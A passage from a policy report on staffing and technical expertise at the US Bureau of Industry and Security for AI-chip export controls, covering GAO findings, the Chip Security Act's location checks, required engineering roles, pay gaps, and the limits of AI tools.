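
GAO also objected that BIS counts how many tasks its staff complete but not how long each takes. An application to export a few rifles counts the same as one to export 20,000 AI chips to a data center with a complicated chain of owners. BIS could process more applications every year while giving the difficult ones less attention, and no one could tell from its totals.

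Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to write a long-term plan. When Kessler asked for more staff a year later, he based his case on the workload and did not mention a plan. BIS may well need 38 more technical experts, but without a plan it is hard to say why it needs 38 rather than 20 or 200.

New positions also have to be filled, and at the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of BIS's 585 positions were vacant, spread evenly across its main offices. The bureau has had some success keeping temporary staff. Congress paid for 57 temporary positions after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and BIS later moved 56 of them into vacant permanent jobs, including 30 in Export Administration.

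### Four systems for one license

Even an experienced reviewer can miss a warning that is stored in the wrong place. BIS and the departments that review applications use four systems:

| System | What it holds | Can other departments see it? |
|---|---|---|
| CUESS (unclassified) | BIS's own processing of each application | Only at times, such as during outages |
| USXPORTS (classified) | Applications sent for review, and the replies | Yes |
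| BIS's SharePoint site (classified) | Bona fides reports and other documents since 2016 | If BIS approves a request |
| Classified email | Material for meetings about disputed cases | Yes |

In the Malaysian example, BIS might have a bona fides report that raises doubts about the buyer. BIS doesn't upload these reports to USXPORTS, where reviewers at the Department of Energy see the application. Energy officials told GAO that they don't always know a report exists, so they may not think to look for it on the SharePoint site, which only a few people in their department can open.

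Reviewers told GAO that they sometimes get around this by recommending that a license be denied, because a dispute forces BIS to share everything it knows. These disputes take up senior officials' time and delay applications that might have been harmless.

Departments can also lose track of the conditions they asked for. The Defense Department identified seven licenses from which BIS had removed conditions that the interagency committee had agreed on. BIS acknowledged doing this for five of them, saying that the conditions either repeated promises the exporter had already made or covered goods and uses that weren't part of the sale. Those reasons may be sound, but Defense officials learned of the changes only when they looked up the old licenses as precedents. If BIS removed a condition requiring regular inspections of a chip cluster, the officials who had asked for it might believe for years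 that the inspections were happening.

These problems should cost less to fix than a shortage of engineers. BIS asked for $3.5 million in 2025 to begin modernizing its computer systems. BIS says it would also help if its documents could pass into USXPORTS, but the Defense Department owns that system and would have to make any changes.

### Ten people for the Chip Security Act

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees to carry out the bill. Each would cost about $240,000 a year, for a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The estimate applies to the version that a House committee passed in March.

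The estimate is only ten people because exporters would do most of the checking. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) counted finalizing regulations, processing license applications, identifying unlicensed exporters and writing reports for Congress, but did not list following up on alarms. If 20,000 chips in a location system stopped responding in one month, ten people would have 2,000 each to explain. Most of the follow-up would therefore fall to the agents and overseas officers, who already have more leads than they can handle.

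The ten employees would also need unusual skills. Somebody has to judge whether a company's proposed location check could withstand a copied key or a rerouted connection, and reviewing license applications would rarely have prepared a BIS employee to do that. BIS could hire good engineers at $240,000 each, including benefits, but CBO's estimate doesn't specify how many of the ten should be engineers.

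### Could others do the work?

Private auditors could take over some inspections. BIS already relies on independent laboratories to test H200s bound for China, and Avellar proposes accredited auditors who would check what happens to chips afterward. An audit firm with an office in Kuala Lumpur could visit a Malaysian data center more cheaply than an officer who covers several countries.

An exporter that chooses and pays its own auditor will prefer one who rarely finds problems. To counter this, BIS could assign the auditors itself and repeat some audits without warning. If auditors made 1,000 visits a year and BIS repeated a random 5% of them, it would have about a 64% chance of revisiting at least one of 20 bad sites that an auditor had approved. BIS would still need its own engineers to write the audit standard and carry out the repeat visits, so using auditors would reduce its travel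 more than its need for expertise.

Intelligence analysts working inside BIS could help with questions that engineering can't settle, such as who really controls a buyer. They would also have access to classified systems, where BIS keeps much of the relevant information. BIS has some experience of this kind of work, since its technology supply chain office already uses intelligence from many sources. Intelligence is harder to use in court, because agencies are often unwilling to reveal how they learned something, so agents may have to find the same facts again from invoices or witnesses. Analysts would therefore be more useful for choosing which sites to inspect and which licenses to refuse than for winning convictions.

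AI tools might save the most time on document review. A language model could read a 200-page product manual, find the processing speed and silicon area, and flag that the manufacturer had quoted the speed for sparse calculations. Given the right inputs, a short conventional program can calculate the score and look up the threshold. A model could also compare thousands of applications to find buyers who share an address or a director.

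A model that classified 95% of products correctly would still get 185 of 3,700 requests wrong each year, and people trying to evade the rules would look for the kinds of product it got wrong. So an engineer should check any result close to a threshold and a random sample of the rest. BIS would also have to connect its data systems before a model could reliably flag a buyer for a reviewer, because the model can't use reports it has no access to. And since a defense lawyer can't cross-examine a model, an engineer would still have to testify.

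### Other governments

The countries on the main smuggling routes have their own export controls, but they divide the work differently. Taiwan's trade ministry keeps a list of foreign companies that local firms need a permit to supply with sensitive technology. It added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in June 2025. Taiwan has far more semiconductor engineers for its size than the United States, but most work for companies the ministry regulates.

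Singapore relies mainly on its customs service to enforce its strategic goods law. In early 2025, prosecutors there charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the machines. A fraud case depends on what the buyer told the seller, so it requires less technical evidence about the chips than an export control case does.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips or ship them through the country. To enforce this, its customs officers have to recognize a controlled chip inside a server that the paperwork may describe as computer parts.

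The European Union has a common list of controlled goods, but each of its 27 member states issues its own licenses and investigates its own cases. A small member state may receive too few AI chip applications a year to justify a full-time specialist. BIS has a larger technical staff, but it relies on these governments abroad, where its agents have no police powers.

### Is staffing the real problem?

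Some of BIS's worst delays and gaps came from decisions by senior officials. Sheppard Mullin cites reports that BIS put holds on export licenses in 2025 and told its licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants. More engineers wouldn't have released applications that leadership had decided to hold. The gap that let Chinese companies rent chips abroad came largely from BIS's own advice. Engineering calculations also can't settle whether China should have H200s at all, which is a question about risk and trade.

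The rise in fines also suggests that policy direction matters. Kessler blames the low penalties before 2025 on weak policy and says officials were "rubber-stamping" licenses. Penalties then rose about twentyfold in a year, while BIS still had far fewer staff than it now wants. This evidence is limited because large cases take years, and some of the work probably began under the previous administration. Fines on well-known companies also don't show whether agents are finding more smugglers.

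Sheppard Mullin points out that BIS's 2027 request includes nothing to reduce the backlog of license applications. BIS's 38 technical experts would mainly support enforcement. BIS could have asked for more licensing officers and fewer agents.

So policy explains much of what has gone wrong with licensing. The case for more staff is strongest where BIS has already settled its policy and has to check compliance. The November rule on remote access will test this soon. Before the mid-February deadline for existing data centers, BIS will have to judge who owns their customers and which sites count as linked, probably on last year's budget.

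## Which technical roles does the policy work depend on?

BIS wants 38 more engineers and other technical experts, and its job postings give some idea of the expertise it would require. In one, its parent, the Department of Commerce, seeks engineers who are expert in at least two of about twenty fields, including semiconductors, hypersonics, biotechnology and gas turbines. Verification needs narrower specialists, because someone who qualified through robotics and sensors might be very good at the job and still know little about how a GPU stores its secret key.

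### Who decides what

The last column of this table is a judgment about whether a policy generalist could do the work instead. A generalist here is someone with a background in law, politics or economics who has learned about chips mostly by reading.

| Role | Decision it informs | Knowledge it takes | Usual employers | Could a generalist substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip architect | Which chips a rule should cover, and whether a new design gets around it | Processor and memory design; how makers calculate advertised speeds | Chip designers; AI developers with their own chips | Only to apply a settled formula |
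| Process and packaging engineer | How many chips a factory could have made | Share of working dies; layout files; memory stacking; examining opened chips | Foundries, memory makers, equipment makers | No |
| Hardware security engineer | Whether to trust a chip's signed reports | Key storage, tamper protection, laboratory attacks | Chip designers, security laboratories, verification start-ups | No |
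| Firmware engineer | Whether existing chips can run a location check or a license | Startup code, updates, rollback protection | Chip designers, server makers, cloud companies | No |
| Network measurement specialist | Where to put landmark servers and which reply times to accept | Cable routes, internet routing, timing | Telecom and cloud companies, universities | For routine results only |
| Cryptographer | Whether a protocol leaks secrets or accepts forgeries | Signatures, hashes, security proofs | Universities, technology companies, intelligence agencies | No |
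| Machine learning systems engineer | Whether declared work accounts for a cluster's chip-hours | Large training runs, GPU performance, rounding errors | AI developers, cloud companies | No |
| Data-center and power engineer | Whether a site could run the chips its owner ordered | Electricity supply, cooling, server racks | Data-center builders, utilities, cloud companies | For a rough estimate |
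| Imagery analyst | Which buildings to ask about | Satellite and thermal images; what cooling equipment looks like | Intelligence agencies, satellite companies, research groups | After training |
| Supply-chain analyst | Which buyers and shipments to investigate | Company registers, customs data, contracts, foreign languages | BIS, research groups, banks, law firms | Often |
| Inspector | Whether the hardware on site matches the records | Random sampling, signs of tampering, interviewing | BIS, customs services, audit firms | After training, with an engineer on call |

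Generalists can do much of the work once experts have settled the method. Journalists and analysts found much of the public evidence on smuggling by reading contracts and customs data. Engineers are most needed for designing checks and working out whether someone has evaded them.

Most of these engineers work for companies that a verifier would have to check. For example, Nvidia's job posting *Senior Security Architect* (2026) lists requirements including at least eight years' experience and skills in secure boot, attestation and defenses against physical attacks. A government would need almost exactly these skills to judge a location check. Another Nvidia team builds the company's attestation service, according to Nvidia's *Senior Software Engineer, Attestation Services*. Some AI developers now design their own processors, so they compete for chip engineers too.

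Job titles containing "verification" can be confusing, because in the chip industry the word means testing a design for mistakes before a factory makes it. OpenAI's *Design Verification Engineer* and the *Compute Verification Lead* (2026) at MatX, an AI chip start-up, are both jobs of this kind. Neither involves treaties or smuggling, although some of the skills are also useful in that work.

### Three problems from a working day

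Suppose a chip architect at BIS receives a request to classify a new data-center chip. According to the brochure, it has 100 cores, each core does 2,048 eight-bit multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, and the chip runs at 1.4 billion cycles a second. That gives a TPP of about 4,590. With 1,000 square millimeters of silicon, the chip would fall under 3A090.b, the less strict of the two paragraphs on processors.

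But the manual for server makers lists a boost mode that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second. At that speed the TPP is about 4,920, and the chip falls under 3A090.a. The arithmetic takes a minute, but the architect adds the suspicion that a faster mode might exist and a good idea of which document would list it. The architect would also ask whether the die has spare cores that a customer could switch back on.

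A network measurement specialist might have to work out why 400 chip location checks failed overnight. The chips, in Johor in southern Malaysia, normally answer the landmark server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds. Last night the replies took 31 milliseconds, slow enough to have come from Shenzhen, where a chip could have answered in 26. But other computers in Johor slowed down at the same moment, which suggests that a cable fault forced traffic onto a longer route.

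This doesn't prove the chips are still there, since a smuggler could have taken advantage of the fault. So the specialist repeats the check from a server in Kuala Lumpur that reaches Johor by a different cable, and the replies arrive in 4 milliseconds. The chips must be within 400 km of Kuala Lumpur, or 600 km on the most cautious assumption about signal speed. Either limit rules out China, so nobody has to travel to inspect the chips.

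A machine learning systems engineer working for a treaty inspectorate could spend a whole day checking whether an operator's declared chip use is plausible. For example, an operator might declare that it used 5 million chip-hours on H100s to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so this job would need 4.2 × 10^24 operations. If a well-run cluster gets 40% of the H100's theoretical sixteen-bit speed, the job should have taken about 2.9 million chip-hours, roughly 2.1 million fewer than declared.

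The missing 2.1 million would be enough to train a secret model with about 70% as much computing as the declared one. But the operator may instead have run its cluster badly, since broken machines, restarts and slow links between racks can easily waste that much time. The engineer would ask for the failure logs, then have the operator repeat a short stretch of the training while inspectors timed it.

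A generalist could follow all three explanations afterward, but would have had trouble knowing what to ask.

### "Potentially infeasible"

Most members of Congress had no way to judge for themselves the industry's claims about the Chip Security Act. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposes "blanket mandates" for "potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms." The association also joined CCIA and other industry groups in a letter urging Congress to have the industry and NIST, the US standards agency, evaluate such technology before requiring it.

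Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor of the bill, had a stronger technical background. He had worked as a particle physicist and designed several computer chips. S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025) describes him as the only physicist in Congress with a PhD. In May 2025 he said that the tracking technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts agreed, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations also told Reuters that the company already tracked the location of its own AI chips.

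Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story. The magazine had already asked Nvidia about tracking in early October, and Infobae reports that the company avoided the question.

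This is one man's account of private conversations, and he wants the bill to pass, but other evidence supports him. CAIS Action Fund, which also campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop." The H100 demonstration and Nvidia's own Fleet Intelligence suggest the same.

The association and Nvidia's representatives could both have been telling the truth, because "feasible" depends on what the check has to withstand. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, concedes that location checks in software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof ones built into the hardware, which would probably need much more research. It argues that the software version would still deter smugglers, especially on large projects where they would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. So a check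 that lets BIS see which country most chips are in looks feasible now, but nobody has shown that one could survive a determined attack by a state's laboratories.

An adviser who understood this could have asked the association which mechanism it thought was infeasible, and against what kind of attacker. The June text of the bill also allows site audits and company statements, which need no new chip feature.

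Independent advice also helps determine how good a check has to be. Tim Fist of IFP, a former engineer, told Reuters that BIS has no idea which exported chips to investigate first. Even a rough location would let it set aside the chips that are very likely where they should be. An adviser might need policy knowledge to see that such an imprecise measurement is useful, and engineering knowledge to realize it is available.

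Companies that support the bill also have interests. Six of them wrote to congressional leaders to back it, predicting faster export approvals and larger sales, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. A lawmaker who simply believed these companies would depend on industry just as much as one who believed the lobby group.

Congress will probably face a harder version of the question soon. Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, and the chip would have to verify the license before it could connect. In 2025, Reuters described a similar proposal of his as technically more complex than location checks. Congress would be unwise to rely on one physicist to judge whether the industry's next objection is sound.

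### Ways into the work

In *AI hardware*, the career advice organization 80,000 Hours advises experienced hardware engineers to apply for policy fellowships or, in some cases, to move directly into senior research or policy jobs. It suggests that graduates with a relevant degree but no experience work in the industry first, ideally on AI chips at a company like Nvidia. It says that acquiring the expertise policymakers most need takes some years of studying or working with hardware.

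Fellowships are the best-organized route into policy work. The Horizon Fellowship places technology experts in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). TechCongress (2026) places US citizens in congressional offices, where they help write bills and prepare hearings. Its mid-career fellows will serve from January to December 2027.

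Shorter programs suit people who want to try policy first. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* lasts three months, and its main fields include chip export controls and verification technology. It pays $18,000 or $24,000, depending on seniority. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* also lasts three months and pays $21,000. An engineer might hesitate to leave a permanent job for either fellowship, but IAPS lets some exceptional candidates take part while keeping their jobs.

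Think tanks also hire directly. RAND's *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology* is open to applicants from undergraduates to mid-career professionals. RAND's *AI Policy Resident*, a more senior post, requires applicants to show technical literacy in AI systems and computing infrastructure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Technologist-in-Residence Fellowship* is meant for people from the technology industry who have a proposal about foreign policy or national security.

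A secondment lets an expert join the government temporarily without resigning from their current job. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, US agencies can borrow people from universities, national laboratories and some nonprofits, usually for up to two years. The act doesn't cover ordinary companies, so BIS could borrow a professor of chip design this way but not an Nvidia engineer.

The national laboratories may be the best source of ready-made experts. They employ chip designers and supercomputer engineers, many of whom already have security clearances, and they have built instruments for verifying nuclear treaties. BIS consulted semiconductor experts from the Department of Energy, which owns most of the laboratories, when it drafted its chip rules.

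Verification start-ups employ very few people so far. Lucid Computing, which runs a testbed of H100 servers, advertised on the effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* for a hardware engineer to work with chip makers on attestation and secure computing. Amodo, whose H200s supplied the data for several power-monitoring experiments, is another possible employer.

Engineers can also contribute through standards bodies, often while keeping their jobs in industry. The Trusted Computing Group writes specifications for attestation, and Nvidia mentioned the group's work in a posting for an attestation specialist. Governments have their own technical forums, such as the expert group of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate their lists of controlled goods. One senior BIS post advertised by the Department of Commerce involves advising that group. A definition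 that a group like this agrees on can end up in many countries' export rules.

### Pay, clearances and shares

The government can compete with think tanks on pay, but not with chip companies. In the table below, the salaries for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) come from OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* (2026), the federal pay scale for the Washington area. The grades come from BIS's job postings, including *Computer Engineer (Cybersecurity) Job in Washington, DC* (2026). The other figures come from advertisements by Nvidia, MatX and RAND, and from Opportunity Desk, which lists what Horizon pays.

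| Post | Annual base pay |
|---|---|
| BIS computer engineer (grades 12–13) | $102,415–158,322 |
| BIS general engineer (grades 13–14) | $121,785–187,093 |
| BIS senior engineer (grade 15) | $169,279–197,200 |
| RAND policy resident, specialist level | $126,400–183,300 |
| Horizon fellow | $130,000 |
| Horizon senior fellow | $190,000 or more |
| Nvidia hardware security architect | $184,000–356,500, plus shares |
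| Nvidia attestation specialist | $224,000–431,250, plus shares |
| MatX compute verification lead | $120,000–600,000, plus shares |

Nvidia's lowest salary for a hardware security architect is close to the most that BIS can pay a grade 14 engineer. The jobs aren't equivalent, since Nvidia wants more specialized experience. Some engineers would also accept much less money to work on national security, and BIS needs only a few dozen of them.

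Closing the pay gap would cost about $6.5 million a year, less than 1.5% of the $450 million that the administration wants for BIS in 2027. That would give each of the 38 new technical experts an extra $170,000 a year, enough to bring a grade 14 engineer to the top of Nvidia's range for security architects. The obstacle is the pay scale, which stops at $197,200. Congress could exempt a small number of technical posts from it, as it has for some other specialists in government.

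Security clearances further reduce the number of eligible candidates. Both of the general engineering posts require US citizenship and a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence, which rules out many of the foreign engineers who work for American chip companies. For the grade 15 post, the background investigation has to finish before the new employee can start. Investigations at this level often take many months, and a candidate with a good offer from Nvidia may not wait that long.

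BIS needs some people with security clearances, because license reviews use classified systems and intelligence about buyers. But an engineer who classifies chips from data sheets could do much of the job without a clearance. With a few unclassified engineering posts, BIS could put people to work sooner, although they couldn't help with the most suspicious buyers. A clearance can also complicate treaty work, because Americans who hold one have to report many of their foreign contacts, and a joint test would involve working beside Chinese engineers for weeks.

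Financial conflicts of interest are a problem for the engineers BIS most needs. BIS engineers have to disclose their finances confidentially, and federal law generally bars employees from official work that affects their own investments. An engineer who came from Nvidia with a large shareholding would have to sell it or stay out of cases involving Nvidia, which could be most of the job. Even after selling, an engineer who hoped to return to the industry might be reluctant to annoy a future employer.

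Few people learn how a GPU's firmware works without working in the industry, so excluding everyone who has worked there would be worse than managing their conflicts of interest. It makes more sense to have them disclose their interests, keep them off their former employer's cases for a time, and ask a second expert to check important decisions. The same applies to experts outside government. Amodo and Lucid, for example, understand verification hardware well but would gain if governments required it.

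### Few people know both chips and policy

Few people combine these skills, though nobody seems to have counted them recently. 80,000 Hours estimated that in mid-2023 the equivalent of 10 to 20 people worked full time on compute governance, the use of computing hardware to govern AI, and another 3 to 12 on forecasting AI progress from hardware trends. The estimate covered only people motivated by the most extreme risks from AI, and the field has certainly grown since.

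The backgrounds of current fellows suggest that engineers are still scarce. Only one of the 28 people in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists a job at a chip company, and he worked on AI software at Intel. Another fellow did fieldwork in eight centers of the chip industry, and several are computer scientists. Most of the rest come from government, law, the military or academia. One cohort may not represent the field, and IAPS tells applicants that it doesn't expect technical expertise. Still, a program like this will mostly produce policy specialists with some knowledge of chips, and chip engineers who understand policy are harder to find.

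A few experts therefore do several jobs. Mauricio Baker, lead author of the six-layer verification design, and Onni Aarne, who helped design flexHEG, were both featured mentors for the 2026 IAPS cohort. Newcomers benefit from learning from the people who know the subject best, but the next generation of reviewers will also have trained under the experts whose designs they should be reviewing.

### Could AI models supply the expertise?

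Chip companies are already using AI for work that recently required large teams. Architect's *Member of Technical Staff, Design Verification* describes an 18-person start-up whose AI-generated chip designs are going into high-volume production at TSMC. AI that can do this can surely also help a BIS official understand a chip.

Yet Architect placed that advertisement to find engineers with 10 to 15 years' experience to check the AI's designs. Normal Computing's *Hardware Engineer, Design Verification* role also includes reviewing material that the company's AI produces. Both companies have strong reasons to automate, but they still want experienced people to look for mistakes. However, a job posting reflects only what a company needs this year, and models are improving quickly. The more lasting change may be that each expert can do far more, which would help an agency that struggles to hire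 them.

AI models will probably help most where someone can easily check their answers. In cryptography, for example, a computer can check a formal proof that a protocol is secure, whoever wrote it. An engineer can likewise test a reported firmware flaw by running the attack. In the classification example, a current model given both the brochure and the manual would very likely identify the boost mode. If the company had supplied only the brochure, the model would have to flag that something might be missing, as a good engineer would, and BIS would still have to demand the manual.

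AI models can help policy staff more with gaps in technical knowledge than with information that companies keep private. During the argument over the Chip Security Act, a congressional aide could have used a good model to learn in an afternoon how timing a chip's signed reply limits how far away the chip can be. The aide couldn't have learned from the model how well Nvidia protects its keys, because Nvidia doesn't publish the details. An independent expert with legal access to the design could find out, perhaps with a model's help. Inspectors can also use a model to choose which servers to test, but someone still has to go into the warehouse and switch them on.

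Both sides of a treaty would also have to trust the model. China has no more reason to accept an American model's assessment of its data centers than a certificate from an American chip. Some of the best models also come from the companies being inspected, so inspectors might use OpenAI's model to check OpenAI's own training run. Each side could use its own models to look for problems, then present evidence that the other side's engineers could reproduce. Both countries would need engineers who could reproduce that evidence and recognize a model's mistakes.
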